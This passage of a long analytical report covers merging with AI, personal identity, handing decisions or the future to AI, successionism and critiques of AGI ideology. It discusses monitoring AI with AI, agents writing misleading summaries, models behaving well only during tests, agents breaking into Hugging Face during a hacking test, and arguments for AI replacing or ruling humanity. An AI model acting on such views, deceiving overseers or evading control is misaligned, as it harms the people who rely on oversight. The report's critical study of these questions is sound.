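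Implants have improved quickly and may well reach the speed of ordinary speech soon. Going far past that speed is a different problem, because today's speech systems decode the commands that a patient's brain sends to the tongue and larynx as he tries to talk. He might be able to try somewhat faster than a real mouth could move, but he still has to decide what to say. In *The Merge*, a cover story for *LIFE*, Vance doesn't claim to know how fast implants will progress, even though he has visited Neuralink dozens of times since 2018.

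### Keeping up with a thousand agents

Even if Musk is right and someone builds a link that makes people ten times faster, they still won't be able to follow what AI does. A woman in charge of a thousand AI agents, each writing 50 tokens a second, would have 50,000 tokens a second to read. At about 250 words a minute, or 5.5 tokens a second, she could read about 0.01% of their output. The link would raise that to about 0.1%.

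The agents would write 4.3 billion tokens in a day. She would need almost 25 years to read them without sleeping, or two and a half years with the link. If the number of agents doubled every year, the growth would cancel her tenfold gain in less than three and a half years.

Defenders of merging can reply that supervisors don't read everything. The head of a hospital doesn't watch every operation. She reads summaries, asks questions and makes a few important decisions. The decision whether to approve a drug may be a single bit. Neuralink has already tried something like this. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink : privé de parole, il téléphone de nouveau à sa femme* reports that a patient can imagine saying "Hey Neuralink" followed by a task, which an agent based on Musk's Grok then carries out on his computer.

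This is a good reply to the arithmetic, but it also removes most of the need for the implant. If a few words are enough to supervise an AI, a healthy person can say them aloud. The hard part is knowing whether the summary is accurate and includes what matters. If the agents write it, she has to trust them, and a faster link wouldn't help her detect a misleading summary. Better ways of checking AI would help her much more than an implant.

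An implant might still give an AI information that people express badly. A person may feel uneasy about a plan before she can explain why, and Jiang notes that a good interface could pick up signs of error, attention and emotion. An AI that detected her unease could stop and ask about it. This seems to be the best argument for using a high-bandwidth link to supervise AI, though nobody has shown that it works, and it would depend on the AI having the goal of finding out what people think.

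Merging also may not keep people competitive with AI. For some years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, people playing chess with a computer's help could beat computers playing alone. Then the programs became so strong that a human partner seldom added anything. A merged person could likewise stay competitive only while her biological part contributed something AI lacked. Otherwise a company would do better with the AI alone. Zheng and Meister expect machines eventually to run roads and other places at speeds people can't follow, and they advise people to stay out of the way, as snails should avoid motorways.

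OpenAI has said that limits on AI could loosen as human abilities grow, which gives anyone who wants stronger AI a reason to welcome enhancement. But if thought is slow, a faster link between brain and computer won't raise those abilities much. People would have to change the thinking itself, which is why Kurzweil wants to add computing power to the brain and other transhumanists want to do without the brain.

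### Whether the merged person survives

Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* objects that humanity would disappear even in the outcome Altman considers good, because people would either die out or turn into something else. Whether turning into something else is a kind of death depends on what makes someone the same person over time. Children, for example, change enormously as they grow up, and nobody thinks this kills them.

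The philosopher Derek Parfit approached the problem with an imaginary machine in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). It records every cell in his body, destroys the body and builds an exact copy on Mars. The copy has his memories and character, and thinks it is Parfit. In another version the machine leaves the original alive, so he can talk to the copy. The copy on Mars is the same in both versions, but in the second it is hard to believe that Parfit has gone anywhere.

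Parfit concluded that what matters is psychological continuity, not being the same person. Psychological continuity consists of the chains of memory, intention and character that connect someone to her later self, and these connections can be stronger or weaker. On this view, destroying the original and keeping the copy is about as good as ordinary survival.

That should comfort someone who wants a faithful copy of herself more than someone who wants to match a superintelligence. If her intelligence grew a millionfold, all her old memories and aims might survive but make up very little of the new mind, which might remember her much as she remembers being two years old.

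David Chalmers, in "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis" (2010), considers uploading a person gradually. Suppose doctors replace 1% of a man's brain with circuits that work exactly the same way, then another 1% each month. He notices nothing, and his friends can't tell the difference. After a little over eight years, his whole brain is electronic, and it is hard to identify any month in which he died. Chalmers thinks gradual replacement is the safest way to upload.

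Chalmers had already argued that the man would remain conscious. If the man's experience slowly faded as the circuits replaced his neurons, at some point he would see a faint pink while sincerely reporting a bright red. He would be badly wrong about his own experience even though his brain was working normally. Chalmers finds this very hard to believe, so he thinks the experience would not fade.

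The argument about consciousness is stronger than the one about identity, because small changes can together destroy something even if nobody can say which one did it. Taking the grains from a heap of sand one at a time eventually removes the heap. Both arguments also assume that the replacement circuits do exactly what the neurons did. A person who merges to keep up with machines needs circuits that work better than neurons, so even if Chalmers is right, he has not shown that she would survive.

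In *Artificial You* (2019), Susan Schneider objects to merging. Nobody yet knows whether microchips can support consciousness, so someone who replaced her brain with them might end her own life. Outsiders couldn't easily tell whether she had died, because the resulting machine would insist it was her. Schneider also argues that a mind is not a program. A program can run on two computers at once, but one person can't be two people, so running a copy of someone's mind isn't enough for her to survive. Schneider is less worried by devices that work alongside a healthy brain than by ones that replace it.

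Her objection doesn't prove that merging is fatal, but it does mean that patients couldn't judge the risk from earlier cases, as they can with most risky operations. Every earlier patient would report success whether or not anyone had survived. That is a good reason to add to the brain before replacing any of it, and to avoid any step a surgeon couldn't reverse.

### Agar's case against radical enhancement

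The philosopher Nicholas Agar accepts moderate enhancement, but in *Humanity's End* (2010) he rejects radical enhancement, which would raise important abilities far beyond what is now possible for people. He thinks much of what people value is tied to being human. Friendship, family life and human achievement make sense among beings with roughly similar minds, and someone who became vastly more intelligent could lose interest in them. For example, a mother who thought a million times faster than her children would wait what felt like days for their next word at dinner.

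One reply, drawn from Bostrom's writing, is that posthumans might enjoy things that nobody can now imagine. A chimpanzee can't understand what people get from music or philosophy, but that is no evidence that these things are worthless. This is possible, but it is a weak reason for a particular person to give up what she already loves. A child who doubts that adult life is worthwhile can ask adults who remember being children, but there are no posthumans to ask about posthuman life.

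Agar also has a more practical argument against uploading, which he calls Searle's Wager. The philosopher John Searle denied that running a program is enough to produce a mind. Someone who uploads herself gains a faster and longer life if Searle was wrong, but dies if he was right. Agar thinks a person with a good biological life has too much to lose, so she should refuse even if she thinks Searle was probably wrong.

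Whether a person should upload depends heavily on how long the upload would last. Suppose she has 40 years left and could live for 10,000 years as an upload. Even if there is only a 1% chance that the upload would be her, uploading gives her an expected 100 years. If years are all that count, she should take the bet. Agar can answer that medicine might also extend her biological life by the time uploading is possible, and that she needn't value the 9,000th year of a life she can barely imagine as much as next year. The wager gives someone who is about to die anyway almost no reason to refuse.

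### Access and mental privacy

Merge wants as many people as possible to be able to use its technology. Core Memory estimates that making enough gene therapy for one adult brain would currently cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Prices usually fall, but rich people would probably still get the first useful enhancements. If these made them better at earning money, they could buy the next ones sooner too.

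Cheap implants would solve that problem but increase the pressure on people to get one. If most job applicants had a device that made them cleverer, those who refused it would struggle to get hired. A person can hardly refuse brain surgery freely if refusing means losing the chance to earn a living. Musk presents merging as an option, but his main argument is that people who don't merge will become irrelevant.

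She would also depend on the manufacturer for as long as the device was in her head. Zheng and Meister describe how the leading retinal implant companies went out of business and left blind patients with abandoned hardware in their eyes. Someone who relied on an implant to think would have more to lose if the maker closed, raised its prices or stopped updating the software.

Present implants threaten privacy less than many people imagine. According to *Neuralink впервые показала, как мысленная речь превращается в слова* (2026), Neuralink's device requires the user to try to speak or to imagine moving a finger, and it doesn't read spontaneous thoughts or memories. But Jiang warns that better interfaces could pick up words and actions a person has decided against and emotions she hasn't noticed. He argues that none of this should count as her communication until she confirms it.

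Requiring users to confirm their intentions makes a device less convenient. At first, a participant in Neuralink's speech trial had to press a button to start and stop recording. El Español reports that engineers have since tested a system that detects when he is trying to speak. This is an improvement for someone who can barely move, but it also means that software, rather than a button press, determines when he is speaking.

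The law may not protect the data such software collects. The Australian Human Rights Commission found that 24 of 30 consumer neurotechnology companies could sell users' data. Neuralink was not among the 30, so the finding is not evidence about its conduct. But Altman would like ChatGPT to respond to thoughts, and for that a company would have to decode them and pass them to OpenAI.

A device that could also write to the brain would raise a more serious problem, because its owner could influence people's desires as well as learn about them. In 2017 Altman wrote that he had "a very hard time resisting" what the algorithms on his phone wanted him to do, even though he could put the phone down.

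## The case for handing decisions, or the future, to AI

Someone who doubts that people can keep up with superintelligence, even by merging with it, might prefer to let it take over. Supporters of a handover can mean that AI should be allowed to do whole tasks unsupervised, that it should govern, or that it should be allowed to replace humanity. These positions are easy to confuse, but the arguments for them have little in common. A patient can want AI to design her cancer drug without having any reason to let it run the country. Most people who would let AI run the country want it to look after the people living there, not replace them.

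### Whole tasks

People make mistakes that machines could avoid. Road crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year, so if self-driving cars were half as dangerous as human drivers, replacing every driver would save around 600,000 lives a year. People who favour handing more decisions to AI use this example, Mills (2026) reports in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*. They think that once AI is demonstrably better at preventing deaths, keeping a person in charge becomes irrational or even unethical. Human supervision isn't always a good compromise, because someone who watches a nearly perfect machine all day stops paying attention and may take over at the wrong moment.

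The argument works well for driving because everybody agrees that crashes are bad, engineers can compare millions of journeys, and a regulator can take dangerous cars off the road. It works less well for sentencing criminals, because people disagree about what a good sentence is. It hardly works for letting an AI build its own successor, since a company can't try that a million times to see how often it goes wrong.

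### Government by AI

In the *Republic*, Plato compared democracy to a ship whose sailors fight over the helm although none of them has learned navigation. If expertise is a good reason to let someone govern, a superintelligence would have a better claim than any human expert. The usual reply is that skill in navigation only helps a captain reach a port, while politics is largely about choosing the port.

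Bostrom's 2003 paper suggests an answer to that reply. If moral questions have right answers that reasoning and evidence can reveal, a superintelligence could find them more accurately than people do, and people could leave many decisions to it. People's moral record is poor. Slavery was normal in the ancient world, and Aristotle, one of its cleverest philosophers, defended it. A better thinker might notice equally bad mistakes that people are making now.

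But an AI could know what is right without caring about it, just as a con man can understand his victim's feelings and still cheat him. Bostrom himself warned that intelligence does not guarantee good motives, so his argument supports government by AI only if somebody has already aligned the AI. His argument also assumes that moral questions have answers.

Matthew Adelstein, a philosopher who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, wants people to hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs that consider moral arguments and sometimes change their values as a result. He thinks this would be much better than locking in present values or keeping people in control. But nobody could know in advance what they had agreed to. If such an AI announced an unwelcome moral discovery, people couldn't tell whether it had made a breakthrough or malfunctioned unless they could follow the argument themselves. If they could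 always do that, they would have less need to hand the decision over.

Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who would rather let a godlike AI choose its own direction, provided people were satisfied that it was fully aligned. Teslo asks how they could ever establish that. She also found that some people who expect AI to rule don't especially want it to. An employee of a large AI company told her that AI rule wasn't his preferred outcome, but that he saw no alternative once superintelligence existed and that it was better than everyone dying.

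AI could also advise politicians instead of replacing them. Schneier on Security's *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) suggests that legislators could use AI under their own control to draft bills and take in the views of more constituents, rather than rely on lobbyists. This would provide much of the expertise while leaving an elected person responsible, as long as she understood the advice well enough to reject it.

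### The dispute of November 2026

Dean Ball, who had criticised the Statement on Superintelligence and now heads strategic futures at OpenAI, anticipated the dispute in a lecture at Harvard on 22 October. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports that he attacked a belief, widespread in the industry, that machines will replace people as the driving force of society. He thought people held this belief because the change seemed inevitable to them, not because they thought it would be good. OpenAI published the lecture on 18 November as *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), with a note that the views were his own.

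On 2 November in Abu Dhabi, Altman said there "should not be a handoff to AI" and claimed that this position set OpenAI apart from other AI companies, according to The National's *‘No room for debate’ over human control of AI, says Sam Altman* (2026). Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that later that month, at the *New York Times*' DealBook Summit, he and Brockman expressed concern that control could pass to AI by accident as well as on purpose. Altman said "I don't want to be a Labrador," alluding to Musk's prediction about pets.

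Wang's post followed on 22 November, just after an Anthropic employee, Levent Alpoge, claimed that Claude, with his guidance, had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, perhaps the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. Nobody had yet checked the proof. *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026) quotes Wang as finding it hard to imagine people controlling "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement" or a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are. *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that he also argued AI would soon be able to automate AI research, because such research demands less intelligence than proving the Riemann Hypothesis. In a second post the next day, he noted that Zuckerberg had asked every developer, including Meta, to use most of its computing power for customers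 rather than self-improvement. This would reduce the danger Wang described, and it would also suit Meta, which already has billions of users.

On 25 November, Mills reported in Axios that rival executives had Anthropic in mind. Unnamed sources told her that some employees there had reached a consensus that humanity will safely hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often argued publicly for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight, but didn't address what employees think. Mills doesn't say how many of them hold the view. The blogger Zvi notes in *Being Against Handoverism* that Jan Leike, a senior researcher who moved to Anthropic from OpenAI, has disavowed it.

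Amodei answered the same day in a long post, which NDTV Profit reproduces. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that advocates of autocracy have claimed for millennia that it makes better or faster decisions than democracy. Even if that were true, he argued, people should never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security, and this argument "applies word for word against governance by AI". He had mixed views about automating particular tasks, and thought other AI companies' views were much the same. He accused some chief executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products".

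This complaint has some merit. In the same interview in which he ruled out a handoff, Altman said that 10,000 OpenAI agents had solved one of the best-known problems in mathematics by working together for about four days with "no hierarchy". *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Suleyman sided with Amodei against the slogans. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Axios stood by its story. Five days later, OpenAI proposed its limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. These limits would be a real difference between the companies if OpenAI ever held back a model because of them.

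Amodei's comparison with autocracy is strong on legitimacy, because people under a wise ruler they didn't choose and can't remove are still subjects. But "word for word" goes a little too far. Much of the case against autocrats is that they are greedy, badly informed and afraid of rivals, and an aligned superintelligence might be none of these. AI would be worse in another respect, since dictators eventually die. The comparison also doesn't settle how to judge a handover that voters had chosen.

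### What Amodei had said before

Mills cited several of Amodei's earlier remarks, most of which look milder in context. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei imagined an economy in which AI systems decide what makes sense to reward and give people resources accordingly, using judgement ultimately derived from human values. He was speculating about ways to organise society once human labour had lost most of its economic value, and he also listed a universal basic income. He wrote that all of these options had many possible problems and would need a lot of experimentation. Even so, deciding how to distribute resources is much closer to governing than driving a car is.

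His remark that AI systems "will be the leaders" and will order people around was a prediction about laboratory research, made in a November 2024 podcast interview. He expected AI to start out in biology as something like a graduate student working for an experienced scientist, and later to run the projects itself. In a *New York Times* interview in February 2026, however, he endorsed turning over "life-critical, safety-critical cases" to AI. He has also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

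Weapons are the hardest case for him, because killing people on behalf of a state is plainly an exercise of government power. He told CBS, also in February, that democracies might one day need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. He points out in his reply that Anthropic refused to let anyone use its existing models in such weapons, even when it faced legal sanctions for doing so.

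Axios also mentioned an old Anthropic slide, revealed in a lawsuit, that described the company's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Zvi confirms that Amodei's reply matches his other public statements. The closest thing to an exception he cites is a 2023 slide, apparently the same one, but he doubts that the company fully approved it, and Amodei was not the one speaking. The slide is some evidence that someone at Anthropic once thought this way, but very little evidence about the company's plans three years later.

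### Gradual disempowerment

The line between giving AI tasks and letting it govern is less clear than Amodei suggests, because governing consists largely of tasks. Suppose a state lets AI assess taxes, then decide who qualifies for benefits, then plan police patrols, then draft laws. Each change may save money and prevent mistakes, but after a few years AI does most of the governing without anyone having voted for that.

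*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and five colleagues, argues that people could permanently lose control of their future in this way without any AI seizing power. Economies, states and cultures have served people reasonably well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy. The paper stresses another reason, which is that these systems can't work without people. Once AI can do the work, that protection disappears:

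1. Companies replace workers with AI because competitors that do so can undercut them.
2. Wages fall as a share of income, so most people have less influence over what the economy produces.
3. Governments come to depend on wealth that AI creates, and have less reason to educate their citizens or listen to them.
4. Companies that AI largely runs use their money to shape laws and public opinion, which makes the earlier changes harder to reverse.

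Taxes suggest how much could change. In the United States, income and payroll taxes, which fall mostly on wages, bring in more than four-fifths of federal revenue. Rulers also need people to carry out their orders. Some have fallen because soldiers refused to fire on a crowd, but an army of robots might never refuse.

*Jan Kulveit's Shortform* describes a scenario in which the share of output produced by AI and robots rises from 10% to nearly 100% in one to ten years, after which people retire and give up their power while nominally staying in office. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within five to twenty years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more. Competition makes it hard for anyone to avoid handing decisions to AI. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" observes that a handoff is easy to oppose in principle, but that organisations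 have succeeded by giving more of themselves to AI.

People could lose their jobs without losing their influence. Pensioners don't work, yet governments court them because they vote, and Norway stayed democratic after oil made it rich. But pensioners live among workers whom the state still needs, and Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil. These examples suggest that people could keep control if they secured votes, property and strong institutions before their labour lost its value, and they might not have long to do so.

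Boaz Barak of OpenAI hopes that people can stay in charge by using AI to monitor other AI. According to Zvi, Barak thinks the present path leads quickly to a loss of control and doesn't know a good way to set the cap on progress that his plan would need. Zvi concludes that not building superintelligence is the only plan that avoids a handover without being at least as bad as one. He may be too pessimistic about monitoring, but no AI company has published a plan that shows he is wrong.

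Taking decisions back later would be difficult, because institutions that rely on AI can lose their skills, as can doctors and lawyers who rely on it. One commenter on *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* considers this loss of skills a larger risk than institutions being dismantled.

### Successionism

Some people would welcome humans permanently losing control to AI. David Krueger, one of Kulveit's co-authors, told Canada's parliament that some people in the industry want AI to replace humanity and see this as the next step in evolution, a view called successionism (openparliament.ca).

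The roboticist Hans Moravec made the friendliest case for handing the future to AI. In *Mind Children* (1988), he described intelligent machines as humanity's descendants, and in *Robot* (1999) he advised people to "bow out when we can no longer contribute". Parents hope their children will outdo them and don't think it a tragedy when their children inherit what they own. But parents normally die of causes unrelated to their children. Moravec imagined that humanity would have a comfortable retirement first, so his version is much less alarming than one in which AI kills people to make room for itself.

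Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, thinks succession from humans to AI is inevitable. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave four reasons: no single authority runs the world, researchers will eventually understand intelligence, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent agents will gain power over time. These reasons support his prediction but don't show that succession would be good. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) quotes him as saying that "we should not resist succession", but he is more hesitant about the moral claim. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) quotes him as saying that extinction would be OK "if it was really true that we were holding the universe back".

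Daniel Faggella, an entrepreneur who writes about AI, has proposed building a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it determine the future of life. It would have to be conscious and keep developing new abilities and new kinds of value. Faggella doesn't want developers to race to build it, because in a hurry they could easily build a powerful AI that isn't conscious.

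Effective accelerationism, often written "e/acc", began online in 2022 and took its name from effective altruism, which it opposes. Many people use the label only to say that they want faster technology and less regulation. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who co-founded the movement under the name Beff Jezos, goes further and argues that anyone who wants more intelligence in the universe shouldn't stay "perpetually anchored to the human form", and that people should follow the "will of the universe". But the universe has no will, and a tendency in nature isn't good just because it exists.

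Nobody knows how common these views are. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, estimates that about 5% of AI professionals would accept human extinction because AI will be fitter to survive, and about 10% because it will be morally superior. These are his own estimates, not survey results. Teslo has overheard people say it would be acceptable for humanity to disappear if something better replaced it, but she doesn't think the position is popular. She also notes that Musk, who once argued against this position, now calls the spread of superintelligence to the stars a "great success condition for a biological bootloader".

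### Hendrycks's critique

Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety and has advised Musk's xAI, attacks successionism in his September 2026 essay for AI Frontiers. He considers accelerationists less dangerous than total utilitarians, who want to maximise the sum of happiness minus suffering. He thinks utilitarians are more common among AI leaders and sound kinder.

His argument starts from impartiality. A total utilitarian gives a machine's pleasure the same weight as an equal amount of human pleasure. If machines could feel far more pleasure than humans from each unit of energy, and far more of them could exist, the best use of nearly all resources on this view would be to make machines happy. Philosophers call a being that turns resources into happiness so efficiently a "utility monster" and traditionally use the idea as an objection to utilitarianism.

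Carl Shulman and Bostrom, in "Sharing the World with Digital Minds" (2021), prefer the term "super-beneficiary" and discuss a compromise in which such minds get 99.99% of resources and people get 0.01%. Hendrycks compares the human share to a terrarium, but if the resources were the Sun's whole output, 0.01% would be about 200,000 times the sunlight that now reaches Earth. His better objection is that nobody could guarantee the bargain. If voters decided to limit AI's power permanently, a utilitarian employee who thought this would waste an enormous amount of future happiness might release an AI that could overrule the voters, even at some risk of extinction.

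Hendrycks is right about what total utilitarianism can imply, but he has much weaker evidence that anyone at an AI company would act on it. He notes that Amodei once shared a house with Karnofsky, who co-founded two of the main effective altruist organisations, and that other Anthropic staff have had ties to the movement through marriage. None of this shows what they believe about extinction, and he concedes that perhaps none of them would endorse it. He also suggests that the government might eventually block utilitarians' influence inside AI companies, which would mean judging employees by their moral philosophy.

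He proposes to replace impartiality with "Eigenism", the view that people should care about others in proportion to how closely connected they are. This explains why parents may put their own children first and why people needn't give way to machines. But many people feel more connected to their own race or nation, and he would need to explain why that doesn't justify prejudice. Eigenism may not even protect humanity for long, because someone who talks to the same chatbot every day could easily be more connected to it than to a stranger on another continent.

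### Whether machines would be conscious

All utilitarian arguments for succession depend on machines having experiences. If they have none, replacing people would leave what Bostrom called "a Disneyland without children", a technically wonderful civilisation with no one to enjoy it. Some AI models behave as if they felt pleasure and pain, but they learned from human writing, so they would probably describe feelings whether or not they had any. Chalmers's argument about gradual replacement suggests that a machine could be conscious if it did exactly what a brain does, but today's models don't come close to doing that.

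A utilitarian might hand the future to machines without knowing whether they would be conscious. Suppose there is a 1% chance that they would be, and that their civilisation would then contain a million times as much happiness as ours. Its expected happiness is 10,000 times ours. But the same approach gives an even better reason to wait. If that civilisation could last a billion years, spending the next thousand finding out whether machines can feel would use up only a millionth of that time.

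Even proof that an AI was conscious would not give it a claim to inherit the Earth. Dogs are conscious, and it is wrong to torture them, but nobody concludes that they should govern. A conscious AI might deserve protection from suffering or deletion, and perhaps some say in how people use it. Those are reasons to be careful about creating such minds, but not reasons for people already alive to make room for them.

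### Bias towards one's own species

Successionists reply that preferring humanity is only a prejudice, known as "speciesism". The philosopher Peter Singer popularised the term in arguing that an animal's pain matters as much as equal human pain. Page is the best-known person to have applied it to AI, but his view is public mainly through other people's accounts. Besides Musk's testimony, a book by Tegmark describes an argument at a party and paraphrases Page as calling digital life the natural and desirable next step. Jacobin says Page "reportedly" called efforts to protect human consciousness "sentimental nonsense". Musk was on the other side of the argument, so Page's exact words are uncertain.

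The charge is fair against someone who thinks that a conscious machine's pain wouldn't matter simply because it is a machine. It does much less to justify replacing people, because equal consideration protects people as well as machines. A nation that could show its citizens were happier and cleverer than its neighbours would still have no right to the neighbours' land, and the neighbours wouldn't be bigots for wanting to stay alive.

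Bernard Williams defended loyalty to humanity in "The Human Prejudice" (2006). He imagined wise and well-meaning aliens who decided that the world would be better without people, and he thought it would be reasonable to ask people who agreed with the aliens whose side they were on. Dean Ball holds a similar view, which he calls "human chauvinism". According to The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, he argued that people have earned their continued control by building civilisation. The article agrees with his conclusion but complains that he never explains what is good about human life, and says he can't successfully defend that conclusion without an account of virtue.

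That is a fair criticism of relying on history alone, since having built something is a weak reason to stay in charge of it if you run it badly. But most people don't need a theory of virtue to want their children to have a future. If an AI had judgement as good as Faggella hopes, it would presumably consider that wish before deciding that people should disappear.

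## The case that the goal rests on ideology and hype

Most people who want to build, limit or ban superintelligence agree that it is a real possibility. Other critics object that debating whether to build it takes this possibility for granted. They think the goal comes from a particular ideology or from a misunderstanding of how technology changes societies, and that talking about it mainly helps the companies that sell AI.

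### The TESCREAL paper

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the race for AGI to seven overlapping movements. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for them in 2023. According to Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence*, Torres was curating a series on eugenics at the time. DAIR's *TESCREAL* lists the movements:

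- Transhumanism, which wants people to overcome their biological limits.
- Extropianism, Max More's Californian branch of transhumanism.
- Singularitarianism, which expects superintelligence to transform the world and wants to help that happen safely.
- Cosmism, which in its modern form hopes that people will merge with machines and spread through the universe.
- Rationalism, an online community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing on how to think clearly.
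- Effective altruism, which uses evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good.
- Longtermism, which gives great weight to how present actions affect the far future.

Gebru and Torres (2024) argue that the values behind much of the AGI project come from the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, traces the link through transhumanism. Julian Huxley, who popularised that term, became president of Britain's Eugenics Society soon afterwards. Gebru and Torres claim that the eugenicists' racism, ableism and class prejudice remain widespread among people building AGI. They say the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and centralise power, while talk of "safety" helps developers avoid accountability.

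Good evidence supports the claim that these movements influenced the AI companies. DeepMind's founders met Thiel through the Singularity Institute's conference, and Altman and Musk had both praised Bostrom's book before they founded OpenAI. The movements explain much less about Alibaba, which sells computing, or about the thousands of engineers who joined once AI paid well. Globaia, which summarises the paper for a general audience, adds that many people working on AI don't know how close they are to these ideologies.

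The eugenics claim is harder to assess. Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" and developed the statistical methods of correlation and regression, but his belief in eugenics doesn't make those methods invalid. An idea's origins can be a reason to look for inherited prejudices, such as a habit of ranking people by intelligence. But only evidence about today's developers can show whether they have those prejudices, and even that wouldn't settle whether superintelligence is possible, dangerous or worth building.

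In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Brennan questions whether the label is informative. The people it groups together disagree sharply. Yudkowsky wants governments to stop the companies, while accelerationists want the companies to move faster. Torres replies, on DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* page, that accelerationists and effective altruists share nearly the same vision of the future. That is partly right, since Yudkowsky also hopes people will become much more intelligent one day. But a legislator deciding whether to permit the next model needs to know where these groups differ now, and their hopes for the distant future reveal little about that.

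### Testing a system with no defined scope

Gebru and Torres also make an engineering objection that doesn't depend on the intellectual ancestry of AGI's builders. Engineers test a bridge against the loads it has to carry, but AGI has no such specification. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* shows that AGI's builders define it differently. In their paper's abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces, Gebru and Torres conclude that undefined systems "cannot be appropriately tested for safety". They want researchers to work on defined tasks instead, which would mean more programs like AlphaFold.

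Some people who fear superintelligence agree that testing is a problem. Cohen, Kolt and Bengio, writing in *Science*, want regulators to prepare for AI systems that "cannot be safely tested". They worry that AI that plans far ahead might behave well only during tests, and that a test that gave it a real chance to misbehave would itself be dangerous.

A developer could reply that a newly qualified doctor has no complete specification either. Hospitals examine and supervise her, and gradually trust her with more. This works partly because hospitals have seen many doctors and know how they tend to fail. Developers have much less experience of how a new AI model fails. A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but it is much harder to show that the model lacks one. The attack on Hugging Face began during a test of hacking ability. The objection is therefore strong, but it applies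 to the general-purpose chatbots already on sale as well as to superintelligence, and it doesn't show that either is impossible to build.

### AI as an ordinary technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. Both changed almost everything, but over decades and with people in charge. Narayanan and Kapoor think the same is true of AI now and will remain true for the foreseeable future, and they want governments to act accordingly. They are not much concerned with anyone's ideology.

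"AI as Normal Technology" mainly argues that inventing a method, turning it into a product and getting people to use the product happen at different speeds. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly forty years after Edison's first power station, because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work around it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

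Adoption is slowest where mistakes can do serious harm. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because they can't learn by crashing repeatedly, whereas DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself board games in hours.

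This is good evidence that hospitals and factories adopt AI slowly. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly, along with five other claims in the essay it responds to. AI companies are the clearest exception to slow adoption, since they use their own models almost as soon as they have them. If recursive self-improvement happens, it needs only a few companies to adopt AI quickly, no matter how long hospitals take.

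Narayanan and Kapoor answer that their argument would hold however fast AI methods improved, because both benefits and risks come mostly from deployment. The Hugging Face attack counts against this, because OpenAI's agents were still in a test and their victims had never chosen to use them. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* adds that a technology can have gradual effects at first and still be unlike anything before it.

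### Capability and power

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish an AI system's capability, which is what it can do, from its power, which is its ability to change the world. An AI may know how to empty a bank account, but it can't do so unless somebody gives it access or it finds a way in. dkalish, in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, explains that people who fear superintelligence expect power to follow capability more or less automatically, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor think it depends on institutions, incentives and rules. They would therefore rely on limited permissions, monitoring and other controls, and they expect supervising AI to become a growing part of many jobs.

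The distinction is useful because MIRI's argument moves quickly from a superintelligence's abilities to its victory. But companies have strong reasons to give AI more access, since an agent that can spend money and change files is worth more than one that only gives advice. Capability can also produce power without anyone's permission, as when agents used their skill to break into Hugging Face. People then regained control, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. The dispute is over whether people could do so against something far more capable. The essay is less helpful on this question because it calls superintelligence, as people usually describe it, "incoherent" and offers no plan for it.

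### Resilience instead of bans

Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, over keeping AI out of dangerous hands. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) summarises the kinds of resilience they want. Governments would protect democratic institutions, build up the skills and policies needed for defence, favour measures that help regardless of how AI develops, and take some measures that assume people will stay in control.

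The journalist Derek Thompson accepted their view of jobs but not of safety. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), he asked whether AI was normal at all and concluded that its unpredictable dangers could justify extraordinary restrictions on what companies sell. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, their May 2026 reply from the Knight First Amendment Institute, points out that automated tools for finding software flaws have outperformed people for years. Anyone could download these tools, but they came to be used mainly for defense because defenders used them too and had better access to their own systems. For biology, the reply recommends screening orders for synthetic DNA, which helps whether or not an attacker uses AI.

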